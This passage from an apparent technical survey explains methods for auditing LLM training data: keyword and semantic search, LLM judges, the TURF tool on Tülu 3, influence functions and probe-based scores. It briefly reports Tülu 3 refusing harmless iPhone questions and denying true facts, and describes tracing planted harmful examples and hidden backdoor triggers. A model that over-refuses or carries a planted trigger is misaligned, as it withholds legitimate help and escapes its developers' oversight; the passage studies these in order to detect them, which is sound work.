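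Sometimes one document led to the next. A search for "trap correction" missed documents that called the same thing the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". The inventor's papers used "Roman circle method", and staff who tested the system in another city called it the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours following this trail and stopped only because they ran out of time.

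Because the collection was so large, many single words returned over 10,000 documents, so the searchers required several words at once to get a manageable number. If a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each useful word, each relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it, and these chances are independent, then a query that requires five such words finds a given relevant document with probability 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%. Real documents on one subject tend to share vocabulary, so the true loss is probably smaller, but adding a required word can lower recall and never raise it.

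In discussing the study, Salton (1986) noted that STAIRS users could widen a search by cutting off word endings or adding lists of synonyms. But users had to supply the synonyms themselves, and few would have thought of "air truck".

This result comes from one lawsuit with two lawyers, and the software is now forty years old. But choosing search terms that match the documents may be even harder for someone auditing training data, because documents about a subject tend to name it, whereas an answer that flatters the user almost never contains the word "flattery".

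### Semantic search

One remedy is to let similar words match. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) presents a phrase search that allows for substituted, added and missing words. In FineWeb-Edu, a 1.4-trillion-token collection of web pages, it found "olympics gold medalist" 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times. An auditor who searched only for the exact wording of the first phrase would have missed about 99% of these matches because of one letter.

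Yoneda and colleagues also looked for test questions that had leaked into the same collection. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. The looser search flagged another 36, and the researchers read these and found that 29 were genuine. Some were the same maths problem with different numbers. If all 338 exact matches were genuine too, exact matching had missed at least 8% of the leaks. The looser search also misses some matches because it compares single words. For example, it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

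Semantic search usually goes further and compares whole passages. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the vectors' number-by-number products, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the single-word vectors that Yoneda and colleagues used, "medal" and "medals" have a cosine of 0.85, and "gold" and "bronze" have a cosine of 0.63. To search, the auditor embeds every document once, embeds the query, and takes the documents with the highest cosines.

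#### What the shortcut loses

Comparing the query with every document gives an exact ranking but takes a lot of computation. With 4,096 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, vectors for Olmo 3's 3.87 billion pretraining documents would fill about 32 terabytes, and each query would need about 16 trillion multiplications. Search systems for large collections therefore often use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which compares the query with only some of the vectors.

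A common method groups the vectors into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters whose centres are closest to the query. Suppose each document is a point on a line, with one cluster centred on 0 and another on 10. A query at 4.9 is closer to 0, so the engine searches that cluster and may return a document at 3. It misses a document at 5.1, which is much closer to the query but belongs to the other cluster. Searching more clusters reduces these misses but takes longer.

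Engineers also use "recall" to mean the share of true nearest neighbours that such a shortcut finds. This figure does not measure how many of the documents an auditor needs are among those neighbours, so a search with 99% recall in the engineers' sense could still miss most of the documents that show a behaviour.

#### Whether embeddings solve the vocabulary problem

Embeddings would probably have helped the lawyers find some of the documents they missed. If a memo mentioned an "unfortunate situation" and then described the event, its embedding should be fairly close to that of a query about the accident. But an embedding model cannot link "air truck" to trap correction, which it was another name for, unless the rest of the document makes the connection clear.

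The length of the vectors also restricts which sets of documents a semantic search can return, as Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. If each vector is a single number and three documents sit at 1, 2 and 3, a search for the two nearest can return 1 and 2 or 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. Longer vectors allow more combinations, but not all of them in a large collection. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT with very simple queries, and even leading embedding models failed it. An auditor can partly get round the limit by running several queries and reading further down each list.

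A more practical difficulty for auditors is that embeddings of whole texts tend to reflect the topic, while an unwanted behaviour often lies in how something is said. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) found that embedding whole prompts mixed up a prompt's topic with its phrasing. Embeddings worked much better once a language model had broken each prompt into short descriptions, such as "uses formal vocabulary".

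### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads each document and scores it against a written rubric, and the auditor keeps the documents that score above a cut-off. The judge can follow instructions that a list of keywords cannot express, such as "the assistant should not say the user is wrong when the user is correct".

That line comes from a rubric that Murray and colleagues used to score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The worst violations are denials of facts the assistant should certainly know, such as that John F. Kennedy was assassinated. Pedantic corrections, like replying that the Earth is an oblate spheroid when the user asks whether it is round, are moderate violations. Contradicting a false claim is not a violation. They calibrated the judge so that a score above 70 meant a clear failure.

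Three of their examples show the effect of the cut-off. An answer that called a genuine question about a Chinese law on veterans "a fabricated jailbreak attempt" scored 91. One that cast doubt on a user's account of their own doctorate scored 73, and one that raised concerns about material on Soviet pamphlets scored 31. A cut-off of 70 keeps the first two. A cut-off of 80 would keep only the first, and a cut-off of 30 would keep all three, along with more answers that do not belong. Lowering the cut-off never reduces recall, but it usually reduces precision.

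The judge also had instructions to prefer surprising answers and realistic questions, which makes sense for finding good examples of a failure. An auditor counting training documents would have to remove that preference, because an unsurprising document may contribute to a habit just as much as a surprising one.

People can check a judge by grading some of the same documents. In the OLMoTrace project, an expert graded the top five documents for each of 98 conversations from 0 to 3 for relevance to the model's answer. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o grade the same documents. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's, where 1 would mean an identical order. GPT-4o was slightly stricter, giving the first document in each list an average of 1.73, against 1.90 from the expert. These grades measured topical relevance, so a judge's ability to recognise a behaviour has to be tested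 separately on labelled data.

The main obstacle to using a judge on everything is the amount of computation required. As a rough rule, a model needs about a third as much computation to read a token as to train on it, so a judge as large as the model under audit would need about a third of the original pretraining computation to read the pretraining data once. Reading only the SFT examples would take far less.

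For larger collections, auditors can run a keyword or semantic search first and have the judge read only the results. The judge can improve precision, but it cannot recover anything the first search missed.

Another option is to label the whole collection in advance with a smaller model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used language models to list more than 33,000 concepts, then trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens with them. An auditor can look up any listed concept almost immediately, but a behaviour missing from the list would need a new search.

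### TURF

Murray and colleagues built TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), a tool that combines semantic search with reading by a language model. It looks for failures they call "chunky", which arise when a model picks up accidental patterns in the separate datasets that developers assemble into post-training data. They used TURF on Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 released the training data, which includes about 940,000 SFT prompts with answers.

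TURF first prepares the data:

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions, or attributes, of each prompt and ten of each answer.
2. An embedding model turns every attribute into a vector of 4,096 numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the 9.4 million or so prompt attributes into 25,000 groups, an average of about 376 each, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together. The answer attributes stay separate.

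The auditor then supplies a prompt that the model answered badly, along with the answer. In one example, the model was asked to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, but gave a long answer full of code.

4. One LLM judge writes ten attributes of the bad answer without seeing the rubric. A second judge sees the rubric and picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure. When a single judge did both jobs, it tended to produce useless descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".
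5. For each of these three, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data. It compares the vector with every answer attribute, so no approximation loses any.
6. TURF looks up the prompts that go with those 1,000 answer attributes and counts how often each of the 25,000 groups appears.
7. It assigns each attribute of the failed prompt to its nearest group. The attribute whose group has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

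For the mergesort prompt, the group for prompts that mention a programming concept had 847 hits out of 1,000, and the group for prompts in Korean had three. The suggested explanation is that the model has learned to answer with code whenever a prompt mentions programming, even if the user asks it not to.

#### What TURF found in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. TURF traced this to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with 831 hits out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. The model had apparently learned to associate formal vocabulary with requests for code.

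The model also sometimes said that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts, or about one in 4,300, teach Tülu 3 who made it. TURF's count for questions about an AI model's creator was 212. A low count can therefore point to a real pattern if there are few examples to find. The count of 212 also means that most of the 1,000 retrieved attributes belonged to other kinds of prompt.

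Common patterns pose the opposite problem. Tülu 3 often ended its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", and more than 100,000 training examples show the same pattern. A list of 1,000 attributes can cover at most 1% of them. TURF is better at identifying a pattern than at collecting every document that contains it, so an auditor would then need to run another search, which in this case would be an easy search for the phrase.

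In a third failure, Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts had taught the model to push back against users. About 250 of those prompts asked about inventions credited to the wrong person, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The answers correctly said that he did not, but the model learned to reject true attributions as well.

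For this case, Murray and colleagues tested the cause by retraining models with different numbers of false-invention examples and of examples that answered questions about true inventions. Removing false-invention examples or adding true-invention ones made the models deny true inventions less often. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of false inventions. Leaving out the whole pushback dataset also lowered the general rate of denial, so the 250 examples were not the only cause.

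In a similar test on the maths sign-off, a model trained on SFT data without the phrase never used it, so pretraining alone is not enough to cause the behaviour. For the formal vocabulary and the claims about Ai2, the evidence is a pattern in the data that fits the behaviour. Neither was tested by retraining.

Simpler methods sometimes worked as well. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search of its SFT data for "iPhone 13" found several refusals to give technical details of the phone.

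#### What TURF does not measure

TURF always returns a trigger, because one of the failed prompt's attributes must have the highest count. If a behaviour came from pretraining or preference data, TURF would still point to something in the SFT data. The size of the count is a limited guide to whether the trigger is real, since the 212 hits for the Ai2 claims reflected a real pattern. TURF also doesn't adjust the counts for how common each group is overall, so an attribute that many prompts share could rank first for that reason alone.

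Murray and colleagues searched only the SFT data. They compared versions of Tülu 3 from different training stages and found that preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the habits from SFT and weakened others, in ways they could not predict.

TURF also starts from training answers that resemble the bad answer, so it could not find training documents that cause a behaviour without showing it, such as number sequences that give a model a love of cats.

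How often TURF misses a cause is unknown. Murray and colleagues describe behaviours they traced, but do not report how many they tried to trace or how many of the true causes they found. To count the causes they missed, they would have needed behaviours whose causes they already knew, for instance because they had planted them.

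## Influence functions and probes

An influence function estimates how much a training document affected a model's answer, using the model's gradients instead of the document's content. In principle it could find an origin document that does not show the behaviour, such as the number sequences that gave a student model a preference for cats. Probes, which represent a trait as a direction in the model's activations, can score documents with less computation. Both methods rank documents for the auditor, and researchers have begun to measure how many of the right documents are near the top.

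### The influence formula

The auditor starts with a query, meaning a prompt and the unwanted answer the model gave. The loss on the query is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer, so a low loss means the answer is likely. If removing a document and retraining the model raises this loss, the document supported the answer. Testing every document this way would take one retraining per document, or 3.87 billion retrainings for Olmo 3's pretraining data.

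Influence functions estimate the result with calculus. In the derivation set out in *Under the Influence*, *L*(θ, *z*) is the loss on document *z* when the model has weights θ. Training on *n* documents ideally finds the weights θ* with the lowest average loss. Now suppose document *z* counts for slightly more or less, by an amount ε. The new best weights, θ_ε, minimise

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(θ, *z*ᵢ) + ε *L*(θ, *z*)

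Setting ε to 0 gives the original training, and setting it to −1/*n* cancels the document's share of the average, which removes it. The effect of removal then follows in four steps:

1. At a minimum the slope is zero, so (1/*n*) Σ ∇*L*(θ_ε, *z*ᵢ) + ε ∇*L*(θ_ε, *z*) = 0. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per weight.
2. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives *H* (dθ_ε/dε) + ∇*L*(θ*, *z*) = 0. Here *H* is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
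3. Solving for the movement of the weights gives dθ_ε/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(θ*, *z*).
4. Multiplying by the gradient for the query *z*′ gives the effect on the query's loss, and multiplying by −1/*n* gives the effect of removal:

increase in query loss ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(θ*, *z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(θ*, *z*)

The training gradient describes how the document pushed the weights, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement. The query gradient describes how much that movement affects the unwanted answer. Since 1/*n* is the same for every document, it does not affect the ranking.

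#### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, which is the number of compliments it puts in each answer. It learns from five answers containing 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 compliments, and its loss on an answer with *z* compliments is ½(θ − *z*)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the trained weight, θ*, is 2. There, each answer's gradient is 2 − *z*, and the Hessian is 1.

The auditor wants to know which training answers pushed the model towards flattery, and uses an answer with 4 compliments as the query. The query's loss is ½(2 − 4)² = 2 and its gradient is −2. For the training answer with 6 compliments, the formula gives (1/5) × (−2) × 1 × (−4) = 1.6. Retraining on the other four answers moves θ to 1 and raises the query loss to 4.5, an increase of 2.5.

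| Answer removed | Estimated change in query loss | θ after retraining | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 compliments | −0.80 | 2.5 | −0.88 |
| 1 compliment (either one) | −0.40 | 2.25 | −0.47 |
| 2 compliments | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 compliments | +1.60 | 1 | +2.50 |

The estimates give the right ranking but understate the largest effect by more than a third, because removing a fifth of the data is not a small change. With 100 copies of each answer, the estimated effect of removing one copy of the 6-compliment answer is 0.0160, and the actual effect is 0.0161. But removing all 100 copies still raises the loss by 2.5, while their separate estimates add up to only 1.6. An auditor who plans to remove a group of documents therefore can't rely on the sum of their separate estimates.

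### Approximating the Hessian

The full Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 100 million weights, which is small by current standards, it has 10 quadrillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Storing even one gradient per document takes too much space. Many methods therefore compress each gradient with a random matrix, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are, and replace the Hessian with a simpler approximation.

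**Gradient similarity (GradSim)** leaves out the Hessian and scores a document by how closely its gradient matches the query's. Omitting the Hessian can change the ranking. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has curvature 1 along the first and 100 along the second. The query gradient is (1, 1), document A's gradient is (1, 0) and document B's is (0, 2). The dot product with the query gradient is 1 for A and 2 for B. Including the inverse Hessian leaves A's score at 1 but cuts B's to 0.02, because B would barely move the second weight.

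**TrackStar**, Chang and colleagues' method, estimates curvature from the compressed gradients. It averages the products of their entries over the training documents and the queries, then scales down the directions in which gradients are generally large.

**K-FAC** uses the structure of a neural network to approximate the Fisher information matrix, a stand-in for the Hessian that never has negative curvature. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight combines an input to the layer with an error signal at its output. K-FAC treats these two as statistically independent and ignores interactions between layers, so it can replace each layer's block of the matrix with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has a trillion entries and the two replacements have a million each.

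**EK-FAC** keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes another pass over the data. *Under the Influence* compared the two methods on 500,000 sentences and found nearly identical rankings, with correlations of at least 0.97, so it used K-FAC, which takes less computation, for its main results.

#### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum at which the loss curves upwards in every direction. The loss of a neural network is usually flat in some directions and may curve downwards in others, and developers rarely train until the loss stops falling. Where the loss is flat, the Hessian has no inverse, because inverting it would require dividing by zero.

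The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature. In the one-weight model, a constant of 1 would halve every estimate. In a larger model, damping affects some directions more than others, so it can also change the ranking. *Under the Influence* cites earlier evidence that such remedies move the formula's estimates further from the effect of removing a document and retraining.

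Even a perfect estimate of that effect would have problems. Retraining with a different random order of the data also changes the model, and this noise can hide the effect of one document. Redundant documents, such as the 500 "Stay curious!" answers, would still each score close to zero.

### Scoring a sample of the corpus

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated that ranking all the pretraining data for one query takes about as much computation as pretraining, because the method has to run every document forwards and backwards through the model. They therefore scored a sample of 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) for two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. *Under the Influence* followed their example and scored samples of about 5 million sentences.

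Chang and colleagues are an exception. They stored a compressed gradient for every passage in their corpus and compared each query with all of them, without first narrowing the search by keyword. Their corpus had 160 billion tokens, about a thirty-seventh of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

Sampling severely limits recall. A random sample of five million documents would be about 0.13% of Olmo 3's 3.87 billion pretraining documents. If 3,000 of those had taught an unwanted behaviour, the sample would contain about four of them, and even a perfect ranking of the sample could not return the rest. The auditor might still learn from those four what kind of document to look for with a method that needs less compute.

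In 2024, Ruis and colleagues checked whether the documents that state a fact rank among the most influential. They asked each model 40 factual questions and searched the top 500 documents for each answer. They found the answer for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. These figures don't measure recall, because they counted a question as a success if they found just one supporting document, and the sample of training documents may have contained none for some questions.

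For arithmetic and algebra questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 7.4% of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's. The highly ranked documents tended to demonstrate a method, such as computer code for the slope of a line. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others. An unwanted habit might work the same way, in which case an auditor would learn more from many different queries than from one.

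### Testing influence functions on divided corpora

A document that states a fact need not be the one that taught it, so checking the top of a ranking for relevant text is weak evidence. For *Under the Influence*, researchers first established by retraining that a group of sentences mattered, then tested whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. The procedure had three steps:

1. Divide the corpus into sentences with a chosen property and sentences without it.
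2. Train one model on everything and another, from the same starting weights, without the sentences that have the property. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Rank a sample of the full corpus by influence on those questions and count how many of the top ten sentences have the property.

The models came in two GPT-2 sizes and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical patterns. The researchers tested these by checking whether a model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", than to a nearly identical wrong one. The other property was stating a fact, which in practice meant naming both things it connects, such as Warsaw and Poland.

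The table gives results for the 5.6-billion-token corpus and a 4.8-billion-token Wikipedia corpus. The accuracy figures for facts include only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times.

| Property | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without them | Best precision in the top ten | BM25 by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantity word, as in "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | lower |
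| Word order in certain questions, as in "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | at most 51% | about equal |
| Words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | at most 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns, as in "hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, main corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | lower |

Influence functions had their best grammatical result, 86%, on the pattern that depended least on the removed sentences. The model trained without those sentences still chose correctly 91.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples and that the pattern is easy to learn anyway. Reflexives depended much more on the removed sentences, since accuracy fell to chance without them, but influence functions found reflexive examples least often.

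BM25, the keyword formula, probably did so well on reflexives because the researchers subtracted each training sentence's score for the wrong test sentence from its score for the correct one. When the two test sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", the shared words cancel out and BM25 ranks training sentences by whether they contain the right pronoun. The researchers used the same subtraction with influence functions, which needed it to work well on reflexives and negative-polarity words. For the other properties, ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results. An auditor investigating flattery could try the same approach by writing a version of the answer without the compliments.

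K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. GradSim was consistently the weakest, so estimating curvature helped.

#### What the other top sentences were

Many of the highly ranked sentences without the grammatical property were still related to it. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. The researchers found such partial clues for all four patterns, and their share varied with the pattern and the amount of training data.

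For Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% named both. Some of the one-name sentences may well have helped, because a model trained on many mentions of "Paris" is more likely to give it as an answer, whatever it has learned about France. Others may have ranked highly because the researchers scaled every gradient to the same length, so that a few very large ones would not dominate. This scaling gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence. About 22% of the top sentences had no main verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

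These figures measure the share of top-ranked sentences that show a property. A sentence without the property might still be an origin document, and retraining tested the sentences with the property only as a group. The 26% for Wikipedia facts may therefore underestimate the share of top sentences that contributed to the answer, but nobody removed the other sentences to check.

The figures also don't measure recall. If a sample contains 10,000 sentences with a grammatical pattern, a top ten with 86% precision includes fewer than nine of them, so recall is below 0.1%. For facts, the researchers also added to the sample every sentence that named both things in the fact, so sampling could not leave any of them out. An auditor who doesn't know the answer in advance can't identify which sentences to add.

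All the models were small and shared one basic design, and the researchers trained each version only once. Larger models may learn from more loosely related sentences, which would lower precision as measured here even if the rankings were correct.

### Recall on invented facts

Measuring recall requires a complete list of the documents that taught a model a given fact, and the easiest way to get one is to invent the fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made up functions that each return a single fixed value and gave them names that no model had seen. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents describing 50 such functions, then asked it for their values using wording that appeared in none of the documents.

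Yu and colleagues counted how many of the *N* documents describing a function were among the top *N* results. With one document per function, EK-FAC had a recall of 0.70 and TRAK, another method based on compressed gradients, about 0.9. With 50 differently worded documents per function, recall fell to 0.45 for EK-FAC and below 0.1 for TRAK. Most other gradient methods did badly throughout. BM25 did well because the function's name appeared in both the question and the documents.

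This is a problem for anyone tracing a habit that a model learned from many documents. The measure is also generous because it sets the length of the list to *N*, the number of documents sought, which makes precision equal to recall. A real auditor would not know *N* and would have to guess where to stop reading.

When Yu and colleagues added lines that copied the question's wording but described other functions, TRAK's recall fell to nearly zero. EK-FAC's also fell.

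#### Why the signal gets lost

Usually only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the standard score averages over all of them. The usual loss also gives little weight to a token that the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, then

∇(−log *p*) = (1 − *p*) × ∇(−log[*p*/(1 − *p*)])

The left side is the gradient of the ordinary loss. The right side is the gradient of the negative log-odds, multiplied by 1 − *p*. At a probability of 0.99, the ordinary gradient is only 1% of the log-odds gradient. A model that has learned a fact well assigns high probability to its tokens, so the ordinary loss produces small gradients for the tokens that an auditor is looking for.

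Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. For a simple gradient-matching method with 50 documents per function, the new loss alone raised recall from 0.01 to 0.35. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens, with the original loss, raised it to 0.30, and both changes together raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all the test settings, the average gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

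They also tested the new loss on an existing collection of facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased it from 30% to 46%. So at least part of the poor performance of earlier methods came from a choice that is easy to fix. But every test question had a one-token answer, so the results may not apply to behaviours like flattery, which can't be traced to a single token in a paragraph.

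### Finding planted harmful examples

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed a small number of harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data and tried to trace harmful answers back to them. On three models, standard influence functions had a precision of 0.1% to 3.5% in the top ten results. LESS, which compares scaled gradients from a low-rank adapter, reached 90% to 98%. Unscaled scores may have failed partly because a few examples with very large gradients ranked highest.

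Li and colleagues' own method, RepT, reached 99% to 100%. It represents each example by the model's activations at the end of the prompt and a gradient showing how those activations should change to start the answer. The harmful examples in such a test tend to resemble one another and the query, so the test favours methods that measure similarity. When the planted examples instead taught the model to respond to a hidden trigger, LESS fell to between 6% and 24%, while RepT stayed at 100%.

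In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) compared methods on a harder task, finding 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one. It also gives recall in the top 50 on a separate task, finding the examples that expressed a given fact among 5,473 candidates.

| Method | Toxic examples: area under curve | Time in seconds | Facts: recall in top 50 | Time in seconds |
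|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.292 | not given | 0.349 | not given |
| Semantic search | 0.544 | 126 | 0.279 | 8 |
| GradSim | 0.631 | 1,373 | 0.493 | 889 |
| LESS | 0.659 | 4,801 | 0.499 | 2,607 |
| DataInf | 0.152 | 5,037 | 0.472 | 6,439 |
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 126, plus 247 to set up | 0.460 | 7, plus 462 to set up |

DataInf, which includes a low-compute estimate of the inverse Hessian, was the slowest method and did worse than BM25 on toxic examples. GradSim, which doesn't use the Hessian, did almost as well as LESS. Trying to follow the formula more closely can evidently make the results worse if the estimate is poor.

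Influcoder is a small embedding model that Kachler and colleagues trained to reproduce rankings based on gradients. It came close to LESS in a fraction of the time, though it did much worse on kinds of data it had not seen in training. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar behaviour would first have to check Influcoder's rankings against gradient scores. On the fact task, even the best method missed half of the supporting examples.

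### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

Influence functions can give misleading results because the loss on a query covers everything in the answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Concept Influence*, where a fine-tuned model advised a user on violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. When they grouped the training data by topic, ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, which had little to do with the malice.

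Their alternative replaces the loss on the query with a probe. Suppose **v** is a direction in the activations of one layer that marks a trait such as evil or sycophancy. A common way to find it is to subtract the model's average activations on ordinary answers from its average on answers that show the trait. If **a**(*x*) is the activation vector for text *x*, the probe's reading is **v** · **a**(*x*), and a higher reading means more of the trait.

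The influence formula works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, so the reading can take the place of the loss:

score(*z*) = −∇(**v** · **a**(*x*′))ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Because of the minus sign, a positive score means that giving the document more weight would raise the reading on the test text *x*′. For the revenge answer, the highest-scoring groups now included conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression, mostly from the harmful half of the training data.

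#### Cheaper scores from the same probe

Concept Influence still needs gradients and an inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues show how two much cheaper scores follow from it through a series of simplifications:

1. Leave out the Hessian, as GradSim does.
2. Split each remaining gradient into two parts with the chain rule. One part describes how the weights affect the activations, and the other how the activations affect the result. The score becomes −**v**ᵀ*M***g**, where **g** is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to its activations and *M* combines the effects of the weights on the test text and on the document.
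3. Replace *M* with the identity matrix. The score is now −**v** · **g**, and the test text has dropped out. It measures how far training on the document would push the activations along **v**.
4. Estimate the push by comparing the activations on the training answer *y* with those on the answer *y*′ that the model would write itself. This gives the **projection difference**, **v** · [**a**(*x*, *y*) − **a**(*x*, *y*′)].
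5. Leave out the model's own answer, which gives the **vector filter**, **v** · **a**(*x*, *y*).

Steps 3 and 4 are rough substitutions, so the derivation explains why the low-compute scores might work but does not guarantee that they will. The last step also discards useful information about what the model would already have written. Suppose one training answer has a flattery reading of 5, where the model's own answer would have had 4.8, and another has a reading of 3, where the model's own answer would have had 0. The vector filter ranks the first answer higher, although the model would learn much more from the second, which has a projection difference of 3 compared with 0.2 for the first.

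Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to calculate the inverse Hessian. The projection difference took 142 seconds, mostly to generate the model's own answers, and the vector filter took 57. At these speeds, and with examples of similar length, the vector filter would score Olmo 3's 2.27 million SFT examples in about a day and a half, compared with a month for influence functions. Scoring Olmo 3's pretraining documents with the vector filter would take about seven years on the same equipment, so a developer would have to divide the work among many machines.

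#### Filtering by each score

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets known to make a model misbehave well beyond the subject of the training data. The datasets contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model and had an LLM judge rate how evil its answers were.

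Concept Influence lowered the ratings most across the datasets. Training only on the examples it ranked highest raised them. With insecure code, training on the whole dataset produced an evil rating of about 1 out of 100, and training on a selected subset produced a rating roughly ten times as high.

The scores that need less compute did better than ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful text resembles the trait. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes. A wrong sum does not resemble evil text, even if training on many wrong sums makes a model more evil.

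Half the examples in these datasets were harmful, which also made them much easier to search than an auditor's would be. A more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same score of 67 with an evil rating of 0.8. Smaller training sets generally produced lower evil ratings in this experiment, so the ranking does not explain all of the difference.

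### How far the methods agree

An auditor who can run only one method needs to know whether another would have returned similar documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models of up to 8 billion weights. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, separate embedding models or shared words. Each method ranked 1,000 randomly chosen training documents for each combination of model and task.

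Rankings correlated moderately between methods in the same family, weakly between families, and negligibly between gradient and embedding methods. The pattern was similar in all the models, so it probably reflects the methods more than any one experiment. Kowal and colleagues found a similar divide. Probe-based scores generally agreed more with one another than the low-compute probe scores did with ordinary influence functions.

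Two methods with different overall rankings might still agree on which of two documents matters more. Schoenegger and Roth tested this by training a simple classifier for each query to predict, from one method's scores, which document in a pair the other method would favour. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when a shared-word method was paired with an embedding method.

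They suggest that agreement on pairs may explain why different methods have done similarly well in practical tests. But the classifier's only input is the difference between two scores, so it can do little more than keep or reverse the first method's order. Some gradient methods predicted the choices of a Hessian-based method well, even though the average correlation between their rankings was close to zero. This suggests that the two rankings ran in the same direction for some queries and in opposite directions for others. An auditor who substituted one method for the other could therefore read the least influential documents first.

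The results are also evidence against narrowing the collection with BM25 or embeddings and calculating influence only for what remains, a common way to save money. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a cheap first method from the same family as the expensive one. Otherwise, the first search may discard many documents the second would have ranked highly.

They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods have given negative results. A developer could run several methods and publish only the most convenient ranking. That ranking might be an accurate output of a respected method, but an outsider could not tell from it how many others the developer had left out.

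## Estimating how much a search has missed

In the experiments with invented facts and planted harmful examples, the researchers knew how many documents a search should find because they had added those documents themselves. Auditors of real training sets and lawyers searching a company's files do not know this number. Lawyers estimate it by having someone read a random sample and scaling up the result. Their estimates for the same search can differ greatly, depending on which documents they sample and who reads them.

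### Three kinds of sample

The most direct method is to draw a **random sample of the whole collection**. A reader judges each sampled document, and the estimate is the share of the responsive ones that the search had already found:

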